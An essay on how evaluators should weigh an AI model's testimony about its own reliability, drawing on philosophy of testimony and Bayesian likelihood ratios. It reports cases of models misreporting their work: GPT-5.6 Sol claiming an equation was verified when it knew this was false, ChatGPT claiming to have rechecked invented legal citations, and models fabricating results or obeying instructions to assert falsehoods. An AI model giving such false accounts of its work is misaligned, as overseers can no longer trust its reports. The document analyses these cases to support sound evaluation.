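# How evaluators should weigh an AI system's testimony about its own reliability

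## What a model says about its own reliability, and what an evaluator needs to know

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make statements about themselves. A model may state how sure it is of an answer, what it is good at, whether it is honest or where it went wrong. Any such statement is a self-report, and a self-report about how far people can trust the model's outputs is a reliability statement. Evaluators, the people or teams who judge how far to rely on a model, receive these statements mixed in with the model's other output.

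Suppose a model summarizes some research and adds that it has checked the figures. An evaluator has to judge separately whether to believe this claim and how much it should change their confidence in the summary. The model may have checked the figures with a method that misses most errors, in which case the evaluator can believe the claim but should trust the figures little more than before. If the model checked nothing, the false claim casts doubt on its other reports (its statements about anything except its own reliability), including some that had looked fine. How far the evaluator's confidence should move depends on how much more likely the model was to make the claim if the figures were right than if they were wrong.

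OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the GPT-5.6 models in July, describes a case from OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of its models. An automatic monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, editing an internal research draft to state that an equation had passed computation and verification, although the model knew this was false. When challenged, the model checked again and found that the script had assigned the known target value and that the integral had never produced the result. The same model thus made a statement in favour of its own reliability and then one against it. OpenAI adds that the absolute rate of such behaviour is low.

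Chatbots have given false assurances of this sort since they first appeared. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers who had cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the opinions were genuine, the chatbot claimed to have looked them up again in legal databases. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) points out that ChatGPT could not consult any such database, so anyone who knew how the product worked could have dismissed the assurance immediately. Evaluators can no longer rely on that reasoning, because models now run code and search files. GPT-5.6 Sol could have verified its equation, and a model's claim to have checked something could often be true.

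### Five kinds of reliability statement

Reliability statements differ in what would make them true, and so in what an evaluator could hold them up against.

| Kind | Example | What an evaluator could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one answer | "I am 90 per cent sure of this date." | How often the model is right when it states 90 per cent |
| Competence in a field | "I am good at organic chemistry." | Marks on a test in that field |
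| Honesty or good values | "I would not deceive you." | Conduct in many situations, including some where deceit would help the model finish its task |
| Admission of error | "I never ran that test." | The log of the work |
| Approval of its own training | "I endorse the values my developer gave me." | Nothing obvious |

A model's claim to be 90 per cent sure can be tested only over many answers, because one wrong answer does not refute it. The test is calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. A claim of competence is easier to test but broader, and a model that is good at textbook chemistry may be poor at the chemistry an evaluator cares about. Either kind of claim can also be an admission that counts against the model, as when it makes the competence claim "I am weak on dates".

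A model that approves of its training is judging the developer's choices, but it is also vouching for its own reliability, because training formed all its habits of answering. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models towards a long document, called a constitution, that describes the character and values it wants them to have. According to *Section 7*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed the full constitution to four of its models, 25 times each. Mythos Preview opened all 25 of its responses with "yes", and in each it also flagged the circularity of asking a model to assess the specification that had shaped it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed the document in 48 per cent of samples and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent, so being a Claude model does not guarantee approval. Anthropic wants the approval to be real, and says in *Claude's Constitution*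 (2026) that it hopes Claude will come to endorse these values on reflection.

### Competence and candour

Magnus quotes the philosopher Miranda Fricker's standard formula that a trustworthy source needs both "competence and sincerity". For a model, competence is how often it is right on a given kind of question. Sincerity is harder to apply because it seems to require beliefs, and whether models have beliefs is disputed. Candour is a less demanding standard, which measures how closely a model's statements match what its own information supports, including information about itself. An evaluator can often assess candour by comparing the model's final message with its written reasoning or its logs.

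The assurance "I have checked the figures" can be unreliable because the model is not candid or because it cannot find the errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's assurance was a failure of candour. The model had the information that nobody had computed the equation, and it found the fault when someone pressed it.

Failures of competence can look the same from outside as attempts to hide something. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) received tool output in two wordings, one that disclosed the output's limits and one that omitted them. When the limits were omitted, one agent whose search had returned 20 documents said that the archive held exactly 20 for 1920 and that the results "are all of them". A second model, assigned to verify the answer against the same output, passed it as supported. Agents overclaimed much less when the wording disclosed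 the limits, in every category of test but one. Nothing suggests that the agents were hiding anything, since they were reporting what the tools gave them, which was misleading.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found something similar in research papers written by agents. They re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed an integrity audit. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In this material, checking only that a number appears in the files accepts between 87 and 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers, so an agent could do this check, report it truthfully and still be wrong. The labels do not show how many of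 the misattributions were innocent. Evaluators can also err by treating an unconfirmed assurance as refuted. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict automatic checker, and people could trace most of the claims it failed to verify.

Developers have begun to measure candour separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest reports. OpenAI counted the final messages that misrepresented the work, for instance by claiming actions or verification that had not happened. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. On tasks where the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so about ten times as often as Astra. Newer models are not always more candid, though. Anthropic found its Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It more often obeyed system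 prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) that told it to assert things it knew to be false.

A wrong chemistry answer casts doubt on a model's other chemistry answers but hardly at all on its history answers. If the model misreports a check, that casts doubt on every other check it reports that the evaluator cannot inspect, whatever the field. But a model's candour probably varies with the task. From simulations of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30 per cent less often than its predecessor. In long coding tasks, the same model sometimes fabricated research results, and its serious misbehaviour of all kinds was more frequent than its predecessor's. A good record for candour in conversation is therefore weak evidence of candour on long tasks.

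### Two views of testimony

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for cases where a speaker asserts something and a hearer believes it on the speaker's word. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine depends on testimony, but the speaker may be lying or mistaken, and the hearer can seldom check. This raises the question of what entitles the hearer to believe the speaker.

*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines reductionism, a view traced to David Hume, as the claim that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if two conditions hold. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning a standing reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true. Non-reductionists, who look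 back to Thomas Reid, drop the demand for positive reasons. They hold that people have a presumptive right to believe what others tell them unless they have a defeater.

Each side accuses the other of getting ordinary cases wrong. A three-year-old has no evidence about her parents' track record, and a visitor to a strange city knows nothing about the passer-by who gives directions to the hotel, but both seem entitled to believe what they hear, which favours Reid. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues against him by imagining a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English and containing a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be irrational. Some philosophers settle for a hybrid view, such as one on which adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told and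 small children do not.

When a model vouches for its own figures, reductionists, who follow Hume, and non-reductionists, who follow Reid, give an evaluator nearly the same advice, which is to look for evidence from outside the conversation. For a reductionist, the assurance cannot justify trust in the summary because it is more testimony from the same speaker, so the evaluator has to recompute some figures, read the log or consult the model's record. For a non-reductionist, the evaluator could already believe the summary by default, so the assurance adds little. The 2006 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists the background facts that make this default sensible with strangers: liars risk their reputations, moral education instils honesty, and people seldom have much to gain from a lie. Someone would have to argue separately that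 anything similar holds of a language model. The entry also exempts advertisers and used-car salesmen from the default, and it counts a self-serving assertion as one that a hearer has special reason to doubt. A model's assurance about its own figures is self-serving in form, whatever produced it, so a non-reductionist also has reason to check it against outside evidence.

Some reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is too mixed a category for that, since people are reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. A model's statements about itself are also a separate category, so an excellent record on law or chemistry does not show that the model is reliable when it describes its own reliability.

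### Informants and instruments

Many philosophers would object that none of this applies, because a model is not a speaker. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind that view: machines have no intentions, nobody can hold them responsible as rational agents, and they are not proper objects of trust. On this view, believing a navigation system is closer to reading a gauge. Freiman finds this unsatisfying too, since gauges do not produce sentences. She proposes a middle category, "AI-testimony", for machine-generated sentences that involve no other human directly and strike the hearer much as human speech does.

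*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) distinguishes trusting a person from trusting an object. Both involve reliance, but an object such as a parachute can only disappoint us, while a person can also betray us. To deserve the kind of trust we place in people, an informant must at least present what she believes to be true. Pritchard denies that generative AI has beliefs about what it outputs, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He borrows from Lackey the case of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because her job demands it. Her pupils might feel betrayed if they found out, but Pritchard grants that they "can and should rely" on what she tells them.

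That concession matters to an evaluator because how far to rely on a source's output is a separate question from whether the source counts as an informant. Suppose a thermometer has a small green light that means "self-test passed". The light is useful only if it tends to go out when the thermometer is faulty, so a light wired straight to the battery is useless. On the instrument view, a model's assurance about its own reliability need not be sincere, but it is useful only if the model tends not to give it when it is unreliable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, that a system need not understand truth for its outputs to be justified, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. Pritchard himself thinks that current models fail even as instruments, because a device can be right 99 per cent of the time and still be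 built so that it could easily have failed. His objection concerns how much weight to give the models, and it can be assessed without deciding whether they are informants.

### How training can teach a model a sentence about itself

A model learns how to describe itself through training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across enormous quantities of text and absorbs a great deal of information. In post-training, it learns how to respond from chosen dialogues and graded answers, as each round adjusts its weights to make the preferred answers more probable. Those dialogues can be about the model as well as subjects such as chemistry. In its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the constitution to write training material for future versions, including conversations, responses that fit the document's values and rankings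 of possible responses. Suppose the document describes Claude as honest. A model writes a conversation in which a user asks Claude whether it is honest, and drafts several replies. The reply that best fits the document is ranked first, and training on that ranking makes the next Claude more likely to give it. A model can retain such material in detail. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite at length a document about its own values that appeared nowhere in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document came from training.

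When a model says "I am honest", an evaluator cannot tell from the words alone whether they reflect any information the model has about its own conduct or only a reply its developer trained it to give. That training may well have made the statement true, since it rewards honest conduct as well as honest-sounding replies. Whether it also makes self-reports worthless as evidence is disputed.

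## How much a reliability statement can change an evaluator's mind

Suppose a model answers a question and adds that it is reliable on questions of this kind. Let R stand for the hypothesis that the model really is reliable here, and S for the fact that it says so. Before reading S, the evaluator already gives R some probability, perhaps from the model's past results on similar work. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability once S arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

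odds of R after S = odds of R before S × P(S given R) / P(S given not-R)

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the model would claim to be reliable if it were reliable with how often it would do so if it were not. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of R, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The strength of the evidence a reliability statement provides depends only on the ratio between how often it appears when the model is reliable and how often it appears when the model is unreliable. A statement that appears in 98 per cent of reliable cases and 90 per cent of unreliable ones provides exactly as much evidence as one that appears in 9.8 and 9 per cent, because the ratio is the same. Detail and a sincere tone count only if reliable models produce them more often than unreliable ones do.

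### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability of 0.70 that the model is reliable, which is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Suppose also that a reliable model would say it is reliable 98 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one would say so 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.90, or about 1.09. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of about 2.54, or a probability of about 0.72, so the model's assurance raises the evaluator's probability by less than two percentage points.

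The evaluator usually cares less about R than about the model's other reports. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question on which the evaluator had no leaning, and that a reliable model gets such questions right 95 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent. Before the assurance, the evaluator's confidence in the answer should be 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.815. Afterwards, using the updated probability of R, it should be about 0.823. Certainty that the model was reliable would raise confidence from 0.815 to 0.95, so the assurance provides about 6 per cent of that increase.

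The result depends heavily on how often an unreliable model would give the same assurance. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| How often an unreliable model gives the assurance | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is reliable | Confidence in its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.815 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 0.82 | 0.869 |
| 10% | 9.80 | 0.96 | 0.931 |

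An assurance is therefore strong evidence only if an unreliable source would usually withhold it. Commercial guarantees often meet this condition. Paterson, in *Trusting on Another's Say-So*, analyses a guarantee as an assertion combined with a commitment. The maker of a toaster asserts that it is reliable and promises to compensate the buyer if it fails. Paterson argues that this lets the buyer go ahead while still in doubt. The commitment also makes bad toasters expensive to guarantee, so a guarantee is some evidence that a toaster is good. A model that vouches for its figures doesn't have to compensate the user if they are wrong.

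### The independence assumption

The step from 0.72 to 0.823 assumes that the assurance and the answer are independent once the evaluator knows whether R is true. On this assumption, the assurance may be evidence about what sort of model this is, but it provides no further evidence about whether this particular answer is right.

The assumption can easily fail. Suppose that an unreliable model gives the assurance every time its answer is wrong and 80 per cent of the time when its answer is right. It is wrong half the time, so it still gives the assurance in 90 per cent of cases, and the probability of R still rises to 0.72. But because it gives the assurance more often when it is wrong, the evaluator's confidence in the answer should fall from 0.815 to 0.807. If it instead gives the assurance with every right answer and 80 per cent of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio for R is the same, but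 confidence in the answer should rise to 0.839.

Both patterns could occur in practice. A model that runs an imperfect check and reports it truthfully will vouch for a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. A model that writes "verified" to cover a gap in its work will do the opposite, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it claimed to have verified an equation that nobody had computed. An evaluator who knows only how often good and bad models give assurances cannot tell which pattern applies.

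### Sources whose reliability is unknown

Philosophers have studied models of this kind for witnesses and laboratory instruments. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) consider a scientist who uses an instrument to test whether some consequence of a hypothesis holds, without knowing whether the instrument is reliable. A reliable instrument always reports correctly, while an unreliable one is a randomizer that gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not the consequence holds. Each report therefore changes both the scientist's probability for the hypothesis and their probability that the instrument is reliable.

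A reliability statement is an unusual case for this model because the hypothesis is the source's own reliability. A reliable source will truthfully say it is reliable, and an unreliable one will say so with probability *a*, so the likelihood ratio is 1/*a*. When *a* is 0.90, the ratio is 1.11, close to the figure in the worked example.

When a report is about something other than the source's own reliability, Bovens and Hartmann's basic model assumes that the truth of the hypothesis and the reliability of the source are independent until the report arrives. This is usually sensible. Whether a drug works, for example, has no bearing on whether a model is good at pharmacology. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives an exception. If the hypothesis is that people suffer from confirmation bias, its truth would make human witnesses less reliable.

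Once a report has arrived, the truth of its claim and the reliability of its source are no longer independent, so an implausible report lowers trust in the source. If the earlier model, which has a 0.70 chance of being reliable, asserts something the evaluator thought only 10 per cent likely, the probability that it is reliable drops to 0.40. A reliable model would make the assertion with probability 0.14, which is 0.10 × 0.95 if the claim is true plus 0.90 × 0.05 if it is false. An unreliable model would make it with probability 0.50, so the likelihood ratio is 0.28. The probability of the claim still rises from 0.10 to 0.33, because the model may be reliable. If the evaluator had thought the claim 90 per cent likely, the assertion would have raised the probability that the model is reliable to 0.80.

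Both reports change the evaluator's trust far more than the assurance did. If the model followed its implausible claim with the assurance from the worked example, trust would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed participants short texts in which a more or less reliable source made an expected or unexpected claim. In one text, a nurse or a drug addict recommended valium for a severe cough. Participants gave more weight to claims from sources they thought reliable, and also revised their view of the source according to how expected its claim was.

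The serious weakness of this strategy is that it judges the source by the evaluator's own opinions. An evaluator who is wrong about a subject will lose trust in a model for being right about it. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that received ten reports from one source and revised their trust after each. When the agents had no prior information about the hypothesis, they ended up hardly more accurate than agents whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66. They also failed to recognise sources that consistently told them the opposite of the truth, because they began with mild trust and took the consistency of the reports as a sign of reliability.

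### Asking the same question ten times

An evaluator who learns little from one assurance might ask for it again. If ten answers were independent given R or not-R, the evaluator could multiply their ten likelihood ratios of 1.09 to get 2.34, which would raise the probability of R from 0.70 to 0.85.

The ten answers come from the same model, however, and whatever led an unreliable model to give the assurance once will probably lead it to do so again. Suppose that if the model is unreliable, there is an 85 per cent chance that it always gives the assurance and a 15 per cent chance that it gives it only a third of the time. The chance that its first answer contains the assurance is still 90 per cent. Suppose also that a reliable model has a 98 per cent chance of always giving it. After ten assurances, the evaluator can practically rule out an unreliable model that gives the assurance only a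 third of the time, but cannot distinguish an unreliable model that always gives it from a reliable one that does the same. The probability of R is 0.73 after ten assurances, compared with 0.72 after one, and further questions cannot raise it noticeably.

How much repetition helps depends on how an unreliable source behaves, and researchers disagree on this point. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second matching report from the same instrument always adds support for the hypothesis. They model an unreliable instrument as a randomizer, which tends to contradict itself, so agreement between reports suggests that the instrument is not one. They also find cases where two reports from one instrument support the hypothesis more than one report from each of two independent instruments. In one example, the hypothesis ends with a probability of 0.80 with a single instrument and 0.77 with two. This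 happens when the scientist initially has little trust in the instruments and an unreliable one would seldom give a positive report.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that scientists rarely worry about randomizers. If an economist computes a correlation twice from the same flawed data, the software will give the same number, and nobody would count the second result as further evidence. Claveau also discusses the OPERA experiment, which appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light because of a defect in the apparatus. Running the same set-up again would have repeated the error. Claveau therefore replaces the randomizer with a source that, if unreliable, has a fixed bias towards one answer. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, and a report from an independent source is always better. Exceptions reappear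 when sources can be partly independent, but only where initial trust in each source is below 0.18.

Language models fall between these two cases, since their answers vary between samples but they often repeat the same errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had eight open models answer each of 1,171 test problems eight times. Some were Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning using the same weights. On hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the larger Qwen3 model agreed 61 per cent of the time without reasoning and 74 per cent with it. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, agreement rose from 30 to 49 per cent. Agreement was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons.

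Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and in the overall results the two effects roughly cancelled out. But an evaluator is less likely to expose a wrong answer from a reasoning model by asking again. Althoubi also summarises work by Tan and colleagues (2025), who tested a detector that looks for disagreement among a model's answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied from sample to sample and 0.46 on errors that the model repeated in all fifteen samples. These studies concern answers to test questions. Assurances may be even more repetitive, because a model has fewer ways to say that it is reliable than to get a sum wrong.

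Consistency can even be a bad sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across related prompts. In its medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, after allowing for their scores on standard tests.

Asking a different model is more promising. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that the same prompt can produce a confidently repeated error in one model and a variable error in another, so a second model's answers may vary where the first's do not. The benefit depends on how independent the models are. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) gave people a series of reports supporting an unlikely claim. Trust in the source fell after the first report and recovered as other, apparently independent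 sources agreed. It fell again when participants learned that the sources had something in common, such as having attended the same poor school. Two language models are similarly dependent if they learned from much the same text or if one learned from the other's outputs.

When sources are independent, their agreement on something odd is especially good evidence, because unreliable sources would be unlikely to make the same odd claim by chance. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Bovens and Hartmann, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. A model's claim to be reliable is about the least odd thing it could say about itself, so this effect doesn't strengthen the evidence when models agree that each is reliable.

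### When an assurance lowers confidence

Almost any model may say yes when an evaluator asks whether it is reliable. An unrequested assurance is different, because the model could easily have left it out, and unreliable models may include one more often. Suppose a reliable model adds "I have double-checked this" to 10 per cent of its answers and an unreliable model adds it to 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so seeing the assurance lowers the probability that the model is reliable from 0.70 to 0.54, and confidence in its answer on the even question from 0.815 to 0.74.

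These rates are invented, but real ones might plausibly look similar, because a model that has run a test can show the result, while one that hasn't can offer only the sentence. The ratio could instead be well above 1 if a model mentions checks only when it has made them.

In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, the least reliable source answers at random, so a source's testimony can never be evidence against what it says. A rival model by the philosophers Olsson and Angere allows such testimony, because it lets a source's reliability range from always right to always wrong. Collins and colleagues call sources at the bottom of that range "anti-reliable". Their example is a used-car dealer whose praise of one vehicle over another is a reason to prefer the other.

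Confidence can also fall when a source gives positive reports too readily. Bovens and Hartmann prove that if one instrument gives positive reports on two consequences of a hypothesis, the second report sometimes makes the hypothesis less likely than it was after the first. They find this most often when the instrument is probably unreliable, when an unreliable instrument would usually give positive reports anyway, and when the consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true.

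The same thing can happen when an evaluator asks an agent about a list of optional checks. Suppose that a careful agent makes any given check half the time and a careless one 5 per cent of the time, and that the evaluator initially puts the probability that the agent was careful at 0.50. The evaluator also thinks the agent's reports about its own work are equally likely to be accurate or worthless, and an agent whose reports are worthless says yes 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it made the check. When the agent says that it made the first check, the probability that it was careful rises to 0.60. When it says that it made the second, the probability falls to 0.57. Even a careful agent would probably have skipped at least one of the two checks, so claiming both suggests that the agent's reports are worthless. The probability that they are accurate drops from 0.50 to 0.23 after the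 first claim and to 0.13 after the second.

### Where the probabilities come from

Evaluators rarely know any of these numbers, including the rate at which an unreliable version of an AI system would claim to be reliable. Small changes in that rate can make a useful assurance useless. Merdes and colleagues raise a similar objection to the whole family of models for estimating a source's reliability. They distinguish estimates based on outcomes, which compare a source's past claims with what turned out to be true, from estimates based on expectation, which compare its claims with what the hearer already believes. They conclude that without a record of outcomes, neither Bovens and Hartmann's model nor Olsson's accurately estimates a source's reliability.

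An evaluator can often limit how much an assurance should count with very little information, though the objection is right that a formula does not turn guesses into knowledge. The probability that a reliable model would give the assurance, P(S given R), cannot be more than 1. So if an unreliable model would give it at least 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

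The evaluator can manage without even that figure by counting how often the model gives the assurance overall, P(S), which requires no marking of answers. The probability of R after the assurance cannot exceed P(R) divided by P(S), and the probability of not-R cannot exceed P(not-R) divided by P(S). In the worked example the model gives the assurance 95.6 per cent of the time, so the probability that it is reliable after giving it must lie between 0.69 and 0.73, however candid or deceptive the model is. The method is of little use for rare statements, though. If the model vouches for itself in one answer out of ten, the same limits allow any probability from 0 to 1.

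For rare statements, evaluators need cases where they already know the truth. Bovens and Hartmann describe an archaeologist who tests a dating technique on artefacts with dates chiselled into them. An evaluator can similarly give a model many sets of questions with known answers and compare how often it vouches for itself on the sets it answers well and on those it answers badly. The measurement need not be very precise. Suppose the model does no better than chance on 200 of the sets and vouches for itself on 180 of those. The true rate then probably lies between 86 and 94 per cent. If the rate for reliable cases is 98 per cent, the probability of R after an assurance lies between 0.71 and 0.73. The evaluator can also count how often the model's answers are right when they come with an assurance. This count doesn't use R, so it requires no assumption about independence.

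Measured rates also help evaluators who disagree. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that people who start with different views of a source's reliability can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, even if their views about the hypothesis do not affect how they interpret it. If two evaluators accept the same measured likelihood ratio for an assurance, the assurance will move both in the same direction, even if they start from different probabilities that the model is reliable.

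Merdes and colleagues point out that people who use a medical test do not expect to learn its reliability from their own experience, because it was tested extensively before it reached the market. Evaluators could likewise rely on prior testing to decide how much weight to give a model's assurances. They would need results from tasks like the ones they care about, and would have to repeat the testing for each new model, since further training can change how readily a model claims to be reliable.

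## Assurances that a source would give whether or not they were true

Thomas Reid thought that hearers may believe speakers by default, but that it is ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say he was honest whether or not he was. Reid used the example to argue against using reason to show that reason is reliable.

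If an honest man and a dishonest one are equally likely to say that he is honest, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the answer should not change the evaluator's opinion. The ratio does not explain what has gone wrong, and philosophers have given three explanations. One is that a source must recommend itself to be consistent. Another is that the hearer argues in a circle, using the source's word as a reason to take its word. The third is that the inquiry could never have counted against the source.

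An assurance that a source would give whether or not it was true is different from a circular assurance, which relies on the source's reliability to establish that reliability. If a press officer praises a product whatever its faults, the praise isn't circular, because the press officer is not the product, but it is worthless as evidence because it was certain to come. Someone who tests their memory by recalling the same phone number on two different days is relying on memory to test memory, but the test can still reveal a fault, because they might well come up with two different numbers.

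### A magazine that always ranks itself first

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, imagines that the magazine Consumer Reports rates consumer magazines as well as toasters and cars, and has ranked itself first for 28 years in a row. A reader complains that the editors forget their rigour when they judge their own work. The editors reply that they have no choice. Suppose they recommend buying only toaster X, while a rival, Smart Shopper, recommends buying only toaster Y. If they also told readers to follow Smart Shopper, nobody could take all of their advice. When the editors recommend toaster X, they present that recommendation as a good one, and they cannot do this while calling contrary advice better.

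The editors of a bad consumer magazine could also rank their own magazine first. Making any recommendations commits them to that ranking, so it is no evidence of how well they test toasters.

Elga uses the magazine to settle a dispute about disagreement. On a "conciliatory" view, people should move towards the opinion of a respected adviser who disagrees with them. If the adviser rejects the conciliatory view, the view seems to require its own rejection. Elga concludes that any fundamental method, one that no other method governs, has to be dogmatic about its own correctness, but that people can still be conciliatory about everything else.

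Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, replies that people can suspend judgement about the conciliatory view and still be conciliatory. Elga had anticipated this and argued that anyone who becomes less sure of a method should also change how they form beliefs. Littlejohn answers that this assumes a disputable link between people's opinions of their methods and what they ought to believe.

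If Littlejohn is right, consistency rules out much less than Elga's editors suggest. The editors could not consistently tell readers to follow a rival whose advice contradicts their own, but they could recommend toaster X and add that they are unsure whether anyone tests toasters better. Similarly, a model gives conflicting advice if it states a drug dose and tells the user to follow a database that lists a different one. It avoids the conflict if it sends the user to the database without stating a dose, or states a dose and says it is unsure. So the need for consistency may explain why a model does not recommend a rival over itself, but it cannot explain why the model calls itself reliable.

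Elga adapted the magazine example from Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). Lewis asks which method of learning from evidence deserves trust. People want the most accurate one, but they need a method to estimate accuracy, and different methods give different estimates. He compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that all rank consumer magazines, where a reader would need to know which one to read before finding out which one to read. Lewis calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Littlejohn points out that this differs slightly from Elga's problem, which concerns conflicting advice rather than estimated accuracy.

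Lewis thinks that a good method must be immodest, meaning that it rates no rival above itself. Anyone who trusted a method that rated a rival more highly should take its advice and switch, so the trust could not last. But immodesty isn't sufficient for a good method, and Lewis doesn't think it is a good reason to trust one. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who, when asked whether her crystal-gazing is reliable, says that she looked into the crystal ball and saw the answer "Yes". By the same reasoning, a model that recommends itself avoids one ground for distrust, but bad models can recommend themselves too.

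### Reading the gauge to check the gauge

The fortune-teller also made the mistake of using the crystal ball to check whether the crystal ball was reliable. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines this sort of mistake in the attempt to show from their record that the senses are reliable. Suppose someone lists many occasions on which people formed a belief by looking or listening, marks each belief true or false, and finds that 97 per cent were true. Marking the beliefs already relies on the senses, since someone has to look to find out whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A camera doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph.

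Anyone who asserts the premises of this argument for the reliability of the senses is already relying on the senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from the circularity of "it is true because it is true" because the conclusion is not among the premises. An evaluator's reasoning would be epistemically circular if they gave a model 100 questions, asked the same model to mark its answers, and concluded that it was reliable because it marked 97 of them correct.

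The best-known example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, and Titelbaum sets it out in detail in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. One day it reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge matched the fuel level on this occasion. She repeats this over many days and at many fuel levels, and infers from the unbroken run of matches that the gauge is reliable. A broken gauge would have produced an equally good run, because Roxanne compares each reading with a belief she took from that reading. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "bootstrapping".

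Vogel used the example to argue against reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable. If generalizing from many cases is reliable too, a reliabilist has to accept each of her steps and therefore her conclusion. The problem remains without the generalization. In Titelbaum's version, Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she can deduce that it is reliable from a single "match".

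Stewart Cohen argued that the problem goes well beyond reliabilism, because bootstrapping is possible on any theory that lets people gain justified beliefs from a source before they are justified in thinking it reliable. He called the result easy knowledge. Sophie Horowitz later used bootstrapping against level-splitting, the view that one may rationally hold a belief while thinking one's evidence probably does not support it.

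Reid's view of testimony seems to be a theory of the kind Cohen had in mind. If hearers may believe a speaker by default, a hearer could ask a stranger 100 questions, believe every answer, count each one as correct, and conclude that the stranger is never wrong. An evaluator does something similar by having a model write the answer key for a test and then scoring the same model against that key.

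### The jester

Titelbaum doubts that circularity is always bad, since part of people's reason for trusting their eyes may well be what they have seen in the past. He suggests a different fault in Roxanne's procedure, which is that she could not have discovered a bad gauge by using it. Behind this is an old idea, which he traces back through Karl Popper to Francis Bacon, that an investigation cannot support a conclusion unless it could also have undermined it. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" if three things hold before it begins:

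1. The claim is not justified for the investigator.
2. The investigator knows that the denial of the claim will not be justified for them at the end.
3. The investigator knows that if the claim is true, it will be justified for them at the end.

Titelbaum argues that a theory of justification must be false if it allows such an investigation. He makes exceptions for a few special cases, such as investigators who will lose part of their memory along the way.

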